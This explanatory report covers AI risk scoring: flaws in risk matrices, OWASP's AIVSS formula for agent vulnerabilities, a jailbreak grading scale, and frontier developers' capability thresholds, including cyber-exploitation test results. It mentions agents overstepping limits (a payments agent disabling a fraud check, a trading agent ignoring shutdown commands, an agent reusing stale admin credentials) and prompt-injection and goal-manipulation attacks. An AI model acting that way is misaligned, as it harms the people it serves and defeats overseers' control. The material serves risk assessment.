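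Small organisations use the same form. Edington Parish Council's *Playing field risk assessment* (2025) gives injury from falls a 5 for likelihood and a 5 for severity, for the highest possible score of 25. It then lists safeguards, such as play surfaces that meet British Standards and supervision by parents, and has columns for a second pair of grades. For the 25 to make sense, both grades have to describe the same event. Children often fall in playgrounds, and a fall can kill, but fatal falls are very rare. Combining the likelihood of an ordinary fall with the severity of the worst one scores a rare event as if it were common. It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI agent, which may often exceed its task but almost never cause a disaster.

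### Two scores for the payments company

Suppose the payments company grades likelihood by the chance that the event happens within a year, and severity by the money that everyone affected would lose, including shops and cardholders. It colours scores up to 4 green, 5 to 12 yellow, and 15 or more red.

| Yearly likelihood | 1: under €0.1 million | 2: €0.1–1 million | 3: €1–10 million | 4: €10–100 million | 5: over €100 million |
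|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 60% | 5 yellow | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4: 30–60% | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3: 10–30% | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 2: 1–10% | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| 1: under 1% | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

The company scores two of its entries, the data leak and the action beyond the authorised scope. For the second, it assumes the worse case, in which the agent stops both the fraud check and the alarm. All the figures are invented. The expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the loss, which is roughly the average yearly cost of the risk over a very long time.

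| Entry | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak, before safeguards | 65% | €1.2 million | 5 × 3 = 15, red | €0.78 million |
| Data leak, with the filter | about 4% | €1.2 million | 2 × 3 = 6, yellow | about €0.05 million |
| Action beyond scope, before safeguards | 0.9% | €500 million | 1 × 5 = 5, yellow | €4.5 million |
| Action beyond scope, with engineers' approval | about 0.2% | €500 million | 1 × 5 = 5, yellow | about €1.1 million |

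The figures with safeguards assume that the filter and the engineers do as well in real use as in the company's tests, where the filter stopped 47 of 50 leaks and the engineers stopped 3 of 4 unauthorised edits. Four edits are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they are enough to illustrate the calculation.

Before safeguards, the agent's action has almost six times the expected loss of the leak but only a third of its score, so managers who started with the highest score would deal with the leak first. The residual scores would also mislead them about the safeguards. The filter saves about €0.73 million a year and lowers the score by nine points, while the engineers' approval saves about €3.4 million a year but doesn't change the score, because 0.9% and 0.2% are in the same band. A manager who had to justify each safeguard by the points it removed would keep the filter and drop the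 approval.

Expected loss is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't show whether the company could survive a loss. The company could probably afford a €1.2 million leak every year, but a single loss of €500 million might bankrupt it and leave thousands of shops unpaid. That is a reason to rank the agent's action even further above the leak.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The grades are ordinal, so their products have no fixed meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains this with a standard classification of scales. Subtraction needs an interval scale, such as temperature, and multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability. The payments company started with quantities it could have multiplied, 65% and €1.2 million, but converted them to grades and multiplied those instead.

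The company could just as legitimately have used other numbers in the same order. If it had numbered its loss grades 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, the leak would have scored 5 × 9 = 45 and the agent's action 1 × 81 = 81, reversing their ranking without any change in the risks. Aviation has the same problem. Wolters Kluwer points out that an example matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority scores a remote, hazardous event as twice as risky as an improbable, major one.

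Wide bands also give very different risks the same score. An entry with a likelihood of 1–10% and a loss of €1–10 million scores 6, whether its expected loss is €10,000 or €1 million a year. The lowest likelihood band is even wider, since it includes both 0.9% and one in a million. But near a boundary, a small change in an estimate can change the score a lot. If the company raised its estimate of the likelihood of the agent's action from 0.9% to 1.1%, the score would double from 5 to 10.

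The top loss band has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can get the same score as a much smaller loss. If the agent's action could cost €50 billion instead of €500 million, the expected loss would rise from €4.5 million to €450 million a year, but the score would still be 5. This is a serious defect for a frontier developer. Every billion-dollar catastrophe goes in the right-hand column, and the developer would probably put most of them in the bottom row. Most of the risks that the new laws cover would then be in one cell, with a score of 5.

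### Cox's results

Better bands would remove only some of these errors. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Cox concluded that a company can't allocate its safety budget effectively from the categories alone. He also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

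Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as frequent under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. But a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high, even though the first adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 along the sides of a square divided into cells. Points with the same product of likelihood and severity form a curve that slopes down from left to right. Because the cells' edges are horizontal and vertical, the curve cuts through some cells, so those cells contain risks both larger and smaller than the ones on the curve.

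The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains what Cox thought a matrix could still achieve. His mildest condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. A red cell then can't share an edge with a green cell, because a curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Red cells also can't be in the bottom row or the left column, since every cell there includes risks close to zero.

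Cox added two more conditions. A risk that grows in both likelihood and severity must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red, and cells that contain equal risks should share a colour, at least for red and green. With three colours, only one pattern meets all the conditions on a three-by-three grid, and only one does on a four-by-four grid. In both, the whole bottom row and left column are green. Companies seldom check their colours against such conditions. JPT reports that most of the oil and gas papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently.

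The payments company's grid fails even weak consistency. An entry with a 0.9% likelihood and a €90 million loss scores 4, which is green, but its expected loss of €0.81 million exceeds that of the leak, which is rated red.

A green bottom row gives the lowest rating to every rare event, however severe. Cox's conditions lead to a green bottom row only because his severity scale stops at 1. On the payments company's grid, the cell for rare events with losses over €100 million covers everything from a negligible risk to an unlimited one, so neither green nor red can be consistent there. The only remaining option is yellow, which gives the board almost no information.

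Cox's most damaging result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with a two-by-two grid, where one high grade and one low grade make a medium risk, and two low grades make a low risk. Suppose "high" starts at 0.5, and likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 counts as medium, but its risk, measured as likelihood times severity, is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a likelihood of 0.40 counts as low, but its risk is 0.14. In this example, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

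Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many settings where people use risk matrices, because safety work has made the most severe accidents rare. The payments register has a similar pattern, with frequent wrong answers that cost little and a very unlikely failure of the fraud check that would be very expensive.

They then tested the result on 12 infections that could contaminate donated blood in Canada, using data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Risks rated low varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3 on their scale, but every risk rated medium was larger than every risk rated low. They found the reversal that Cox predicted only after adding four artificial data points, generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. The flaw is real, but whether it affects a company's register depends on where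 the risks lie on the grid. A dataset of 12 infections, none rated above medium, can't show how common the problem is.

### How far raters agree

Even a perfect grid needs accurate grades, and experts often disagree about them. In research at a large European airline, *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016) found low to moderate agreement among ten accident investigators who assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events. The study also used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found that only four could reliably serve as experts. The investigators were rating past events in an industry with decades of accident records, whereas staff who have to predict what a new AI agent will do have much less evidence.

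More discussion may not help much. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure and travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the variation to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom acknowledge. If that is right, two managers could agree on every fact about the payments agent and still grade it differently.

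A more detailed form has limited effect too. Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, used a questionnaire to test whether raters would agree more about information security risks if each threat description was split into smaller parts. Overall, the ratings depended on the rater as much as before, but there were strong indications of better agreement among the raters with the most expertise. The payments company might therefore gain more from choosing raters who know the agent well than from redesigning the form.

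Some disagreement comes from the wording of the grades. *Hazard Identification and Risk Prioritization Among Vendors and Visitors*, a study of a market in Padang, Indonesia, uses the grade descriptions from the Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360. A "likely" event "will probably occur in most circumstances", and an "almost certain" one is "expected to occur in most circumstances". These are hard to tell apart. The assessors in Padang discussed their scores until they reached consensus, which is common practice, but a company that records only the consensus loses useful evidence. If the head of fraud privately gives an event a 1 for likelihood and the head of engineering gives it a 4, the company should find out what one of them knows that the other doesn't.

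### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of the matrix accept many of these criticisms. Talbot (2018) acknowledges that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can get misleading ratings from it. Vatanpour and colleagues confirmed Cox's concern but still oppose abandoning matrices altogether. They think building one can start a valuable discussion among staff about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. They also offer no viable alternative for risks whose frequency and severity are unknown in advance, and they want the result to be only one input to a decision.

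A small team can also use the matrix to grade 40 entries in an afternoon. The grades record estimates that others can check later, and that many companies might never write down without a matrix. If the head of engineering writes "under 1% a year" and the event happens twice in 18 months, the estimate was very probably wrong, and her colleagues can see that.

These are good reasons to record a likelihood and a severity, but not to multiply them. The company could delete the column of products and still have the discussion, the record and the later check. It would lose a quick way to sort the register, but that sorting put the leak above the agent's action.

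A risk matrix may not make risks easier to understand than words do. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.60 out of 18 questions about comparing risks, against 7.21 for people who read a short paragraph instead, a difference that was not statistically significant.

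### Repairs

The easiest fix is to define every band in numbers, as the payments company did. Verbal definitions leave gaps even in mature industries. Krisper points out that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has one exposure class for situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next for those an average driver meets "once a month or more often". An engineer can't tell where something that happens six times a year belongs. Numerical bands remove this ambiguity, but a company still needs evidence to choose a grade. The payments company would need about 300 years of operation without an event to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the event's yearly chance is below 1%, and the developer may replace the model within months.

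Logarithmic scales, on which each grade stands for a fixed multiple of the one below, solve more of the problem. The company's loss bands already rise tenfold, so it could use similar bands for likelihood: under 0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and over 10%. It should then add the grades, because one step on either axis multiplies the expected loss by about ten. The leak (5 + 3) and the agent's action (3 + 5) would both score 8. This is better than ranking them in the wrong order, but the method is still crude. Even where every band has both a lower and an upper limit, two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss, and a risk can score higher than another whose expected loss is nearly ten times larger. The engineers' approval would still not lower the score.

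People also misread such scales. In their second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues told all 1,273 participants that each level was five times the previous one. Some saw the levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second group averaged 10.39 correct answers out of 18, against 7.61 for the first, and stayed clearly ahead when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the axis. The participants were not risk managers, who might do better with either scale. Even so, changing the labels is easy, and a board member who sees 1 and 625 is less likely to think that the top grade is five times the bottom one.

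The company could also replace each point with a range. For the agent's action, it might write a likelihood of 0.1–2% and a loss of €100 million to €2 billion, which gives an expected loss of between €0.1 million and €40 million a year. A range is much less convenient than a score of 5, but it more fairly reflects what the company knows. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz had healthcare professionals assess the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with two-dimensional ranges, so the method is at least practical enough for non-statisticians. Krisper would go further and replace matrices with full probability models.

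A separate confidence grade helps when the range is little more than a guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn in the 2026 survey that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and they note that loss of control has no relevant historical data. The company should keep the confidence grade out of the arithmetic. If it multiplied the score by a low grade, the risks nobody had tested would look smallest. According to Krisper, failure mode and effects analysis has a related fault. Its users multiply severity by other factors, including how easily they could detect the failure, so better detection can greatly reduce the score without reducing the hazard. Low confidence should lead to more testing or a wider range.

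The last repair is an override that sends any entry with catastrophic severity to senior managers, however unlikely it is. Shellharbour City Council's *Risk Matrix*, from Australia, includes one in its colour coding. It rates a rare but catastrophic event as high, which needs senior management's attention, and an almost certain but insignificant event as moderate. Multiplying likelihood by severity, each graded from 1 to 5, would have given both events a score of 5.

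For the payments company, an override at €100 million would work well, because few of its entries could cost that much. It would send the agent's action to the board, even though a score of 5 is too low to do so. The rule does give managers a reason to estimate a loss just under the threshold, at €95 million for example, so someone other than the entry's owner should set the severity. The override would be less useful to a frontier developer, because most of the risks on its list could be catastrophic. Nearly all of them would go to the board, with no indication of which to deal with first.

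## Scoring security flaws in AI agents

Security teams score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is more detailed than the risk matrix. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system, which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account, and whether a user has to do something first. She then grades the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in other systems connected to it. She doesn't estimate how often attacks will happen or what they will cost. A calculator turns her answers into a score, which is Low below 4.0, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0 up.

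OWASP, the non-profit behind the top ten list for AI agents, argues that the same flaw can do far more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. In a passive reporting tool, this flaw might score 8.0. An agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without further help from the attacker. OWASP therefore built the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from the CVSS score and adds points for what the agent can do.

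Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 of AIVSS on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. This version revised the calculation after more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. The security vendor Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026. OWASP has also mapped AIVSS to AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents.

### Ten factors and two formulas

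The analyst first scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0. She can't use version 3.1, because its questions about damage are structured differently. She then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly restricted | Broad and powerful access, for example to databases |
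| Language | Takes only structured input | Uses plain language to search and answer | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Decides on the basis of broad signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete, traceable logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
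| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on different roles, or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change only its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

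The analyst adds up the ten marks and applies two formulas:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

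Unless the analyst has a reason to choose otherwise, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.00, both high values. OWASP justifies the high threat multiplier by saying that a published attack on an agent is often just text that anyone can paste, and that attackers increasingly use AI agents to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. It also says that safeguards on agents are often incomplete, untested or easy to bypass, so the assessor should have to show that they work before lowering the mitigation factor. This requirement is sensible because people who build a safeguard tend to believe in it.

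### How half a mark changes the band

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker uses a long series of prompts to gradually shift an online assistant's goal, until the assistant gives inaccurate results without alerting the monitoring system. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and does little damage. The assistant gets full marks for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half a mark for autonomy, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which is added to the CVSS score to give 7.1, or High.

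The full mark for self-modification is hard to justify. OWASP gives it because the assistant updates its own goal as the attacker conditions it. But under the rubric, a full mark is only for an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and the assistant in this example does none of these. The rubric's introduction to the factor does mention changing goals, but its description of a full mark doesn't. Half a mark, for an agent that can change only its own instructions or settings, seems closer. That change alone would lower the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

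The other inputs can move the result further. Each row below changes one input of the published example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | High |
| Self-modification 0.5 instead of 1 | 6.7 | Medium |
| Self-modification 0 instead of 1 | 6.3 | Medium |
| Attackers already exploit the flaw | 7.2 | High |
| The attack is only theoretical | 4.7 | Medium |
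| Partial safeguards | 5.9 | Medium |
| Strong safeguards | 4.7 | Medium |

Half a mark matters this much only when the CVSS score is low. It moves the result by 0.38 points when the CVSS score is 2.1, but by 0.03 when it is 9.4. Under the default multipliers, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 stays Critical whether the agent gets zero or full marks on all ten factors. The agent-specific part of AIVSS therefore has most influence on technically minor flaws and hardly any on the worst ones. This doesn't fit OWASP's description of an agent's abilities as a force multiplier, because a multiplier would add most to the most serious flaws.

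The factors also overlap with CVSS. In the example of tool misuse, OWASP gives the flaw the highest grades for damage to connected systems because the agent can reach the company's internal development tools. It then gives the agent a full mark for tools for the same reason, and another for multi-agent interaction because the agent is connected to others in the same development pipeline. One connection therefore counts three times. This makes little difference to a flaw that already scores 9.4, but it could push a moderate one up a band.

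It is also unclear whether the marks describe the agent or the flaw. The rubric describes the agent, so two flaws in the same agent should get the same marks. In the examples, however, OWASP often marks a factor by its relevance to the attack. An agent that loads a compromised software library gets 0 for language because the attack doesn't use natural language, although the agent may well take all its instructions in plain English. An analyst who follows the rubric and one who follows the examples could therefore reach different sums for the same finding.

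### Scores that cluster

These are the ten published examples, all with the default multipliers.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
| Exploitation of a coordinating agent | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
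| Identity impersonation | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

Six of the ten examples are High or Critical on CVSS alone, and all ten are on AIVSS, seven of them Critical. The AIVSS formula makes this result likely for any capable agent, though OWASP may also have chosen severe scenarios on purpose, and ten examples are not a sample of real findings. With a factor sum of 6.5, the lowest in the table, and the default multipliers, every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more comes out as High or Critical. If a company had CVSS in mind when it promised to fix every High finding within 30 days, using AIVSS would require it to treat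 most findings that CVSS rates Low as urgent too. OWASP kept the CVSS bands for consistency but warned that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

No finding with strong safeguards can rate above Medium, however severe the flaw, because the highest possible score before mitigation is 10 and strong safeguards multiply it by 0.67, giving 6.7. All ten examples would be Medium if they had strong safeguards. The hijacked development agent would score 6.6 and the inaccurate assistant 4.7, but a team that followed OWASP's advice to treat scores in the same band as equal would give them the same priority. With partial safeguards, the highest possible score is 8.3, so no finding can be Critical.

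The cap is hard to reconcile with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, since strong safeguards would lower the development agent's score from 9.4 under CVSS to a final 6.6. It also makes the choice between 0.67 and 1.00 the most important judgement on the form. OWASP defines strong safeguards strictly, as ones that the company has validated and can consistently enforce under real operating conditions. A manager who wants to launch has a reason to read that definition generously, so someone outside the product team should choose the factor.

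Suppose the payments company scores its entry on hidden instructions in uploaded invoices. Its analyst starts with a CVSS score of 7.1 for the flaw, an invented figure. She then gives the agent full marks for autonomy, tools, language and self-modification, because it acts on live records and can edit code. She gives half marks for context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, and zero for the other two factors. The marks add up to 6, and the flaw's final score is 8.8, or High.

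The company then removes the agent's access to code, which lowers the mark for tools to 0.5 and the mark for self-modification to 0. The score falls only to 8.4. If the company could show that its 48-hour hold on payouts to new accounts was a strong safeguard, the score would fall to 5.6.

This calculation doesn't directly use the company's test results. The agent obeyed 3 of 200 planted documents, but an agent that obeyed 150 of them could get the same score. The formula also has no input for the number of shops or the money at stake. An AIVSS score measures how bad a flaw is in a given kind of agent, so the company would need to estimate likelihood and loss separately before it could compare this entry with the others in its register.

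### OWASP's cautions

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells companies not to average them across findings. The same warning applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds ten ordinal factor marks, divides the sum by ten and then multiplies this average. This creates the problems already described for risk matrices.

It also tells companies to read the band and ignore the decimals, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 should have equal priority, while a 6.8 and a 7.2 differ meaningfully because they fall in different bands. The first point is sound, but the second is much weaker, because changing one factor by half a mark in the goal-manipulation example moves the score by about as much as the gap between 6.8 and 7.2. An analyst whose finding scores near 7.0 would do better to recalculate it with each doubtful mark half a point higher and lower, and to report both bands if the band changes.

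OWASP describes the mitigation floor of 0.67 as provisional. The contributors chose it by consensus, judging that no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. OWASP plans to adjust it when companies report how well their safeguards work. Until then, the figure isn't evidence that strong safeguards remove a third of the risk.

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting the agent by reducing its autonomy, tools or memory, or by adding human oversight, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This is probably the most useful part of AIVSS for a company, and it requires only the ten marks, not the formula. For the online assistant, the marks show that long-term memory lets the attacker continue the manipulation across sessions. This points to limiting the assistant's memory, a fix that can't be identified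 from the score of 7.1 alone.

OWASP is also working with industry and academic partners on decision trees for companies to use alongside the severity bands. The method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a series of questions to help a company decide how to respond to a flaw. The tree for agents is still a draft. A tree could avoid some of the trouble with arithmetic, because it can take a company from "the agent can move money without approval" to "fix this first" without converting either into a number. It would still depend on companies answering the questions consistently.

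### Evidence that the scores work

A company choosing a score would want to know whether different assessors give the same finding the same score, and whether high-scoring flaws lead to more incidents or worse ones. OWASP's document instead offers a December 2025 survey of its contributors' opinions on how severe the ten categories of risk are. They consistently put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. The averages for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the available range.

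OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, but the respondents had worked on the project. It also takes the narrow range as support for a weighted score with several factors, although the formula gives all ten factors equal weight. The survey and the examples don't match well either, since goal manipulation is among the top three in the survey but has the lowest score of the ten examples. Each example is one scenario in a category that contains many, so the mismatch isn't a contradiction, but it does mean that the survey can't confirm the scores.

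Assessors may not agree on AIVSS scores. In the Swedish experiment on information security ratings, splitting threats into smaller parts brought little overall benefit, and AIVSS adds ten small judgements about the agent to those already in CVSS. A company can check agreement easily by having two analysts score the same 20 findings separately and counting how often they choose the same band.

The closest available comparison of expert judgment with real incidents comes from a different OWASP list, the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes made up 75% of the ranking in the 2026 edition, and data on 6,639 real incidents made up the other 25%. The two sources differed sharply on some risks. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident data.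 Prompt injection, which includes hidden instructions, stayed in first place although the incident data contain few cases of it.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block these attacks that few succeed. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the experts had overrated the risk. Votes and incidents agreed on excessive agency, where a system has too much power to act by itself, and it rose to third place. The comparison shows that experienced practitioners can rank a risk very differently from the incident record. It doesn't test AIVSS, whose scores come from a formula rather than votes, but it gives companies a reason to check AIVSS scores against their own incidents.

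### Harms without a technical flaw

Analysts can use AIVSS only when they have a flaw to score. If an analyst entered 0 for CVSS, meaning no flaw, an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 would still score 6.3, and one with the maximum on every factor would score 9.7, or Critical. These scores are meaningless because they would rate any powerful agent as dangerous before anyone had found a flaw in it.

The method works well for hostile instructions and excess permissions. The payments company can describe how an attacker gets text into an invoice, what access the attacker needs and which records could change. It can do the same for an agent that has administrator rights it doesn't need. Eight of OWASP's ten examples start with an attacker or malicious software, and the other two start with a software defect.

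An agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker present is harder to score. When the payments agent switches off the fraud check to finish a repair, the CVSS questions about the attacker's access and the difficulty of the attack have no sensible answer. OWASP's document describes a similar case, in which a trading agent misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to shut down. But it treats rogue agents as the result of failures in access control, traceability and the enforcement of goals, and gives them no entry of their own. The payments company could therefore score the permission that let the agent reach the fraud check, but it would have to test the agent to measure its tendency to use that permission.

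In OWASP's example of an access control violation, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and then uses them. The scenario is difficult to score with CVSS because it mentions no attacker, so the analysis assumes one with an ordinary user account.

The other case the scoring fits poorly is a model that does what a criminal asks. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing emails to shop owners, the software may be working as its developer intended. The identity impersonation example comes close to this case. In it, a criminal uses an agent and a deepfake to extort a chief executive. Most of the marks are for the criminal's agent, including its voice and video tools. The executive's company can't reduce that agent's autonomy or restrict its tools, so the usual advice for lowering the score doesn't help.

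The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks that attackers could use for cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score limits the others, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high rating by being easy to use. Anthropic had earlier published a draft with its partners, and SecurityBrief UK lists four nearly identical measures for it.

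The Forum's scale comes closer to measuring uplift than AIVSS does, because it compares the model with the alternatives. But a jailbreak graded 3 today might be graded 0 in two years, once ordinary tools can do the same, so a company should record the date and the baseline with each grade. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Even the final version would score only cases where somebody had bypassed a safeguard, so a model that helped a criminal without a jailbreak would get no score.

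## Capability levels used by frontier developers

The largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rate their models with capability thresholds and promise certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Vulnerability scores such as AIVSS don't suit this kind of danger, which comes from a model working well rather than from a flaw. The three companies' levels have different names and cover different risks.

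### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is much higher than the Illinois statute's $1 billion in property damage.

OpenAI sets capability levels only for risks that meet five criteria, and three areas qualify. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, it must be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

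| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
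| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

A model rated High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

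The High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline, which avoids the problem of comparing each new model only with the previous one.

The framework is much less definite about the Critical level, where it sets no standard for safeguards but commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap in the 2025 version. OpenAI was still working on filling it in August 2026, when it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach broader than the framework.

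### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence.

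ExploitBench is an automated test that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

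OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real software. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In a separate test, it took under 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system.

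Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class.

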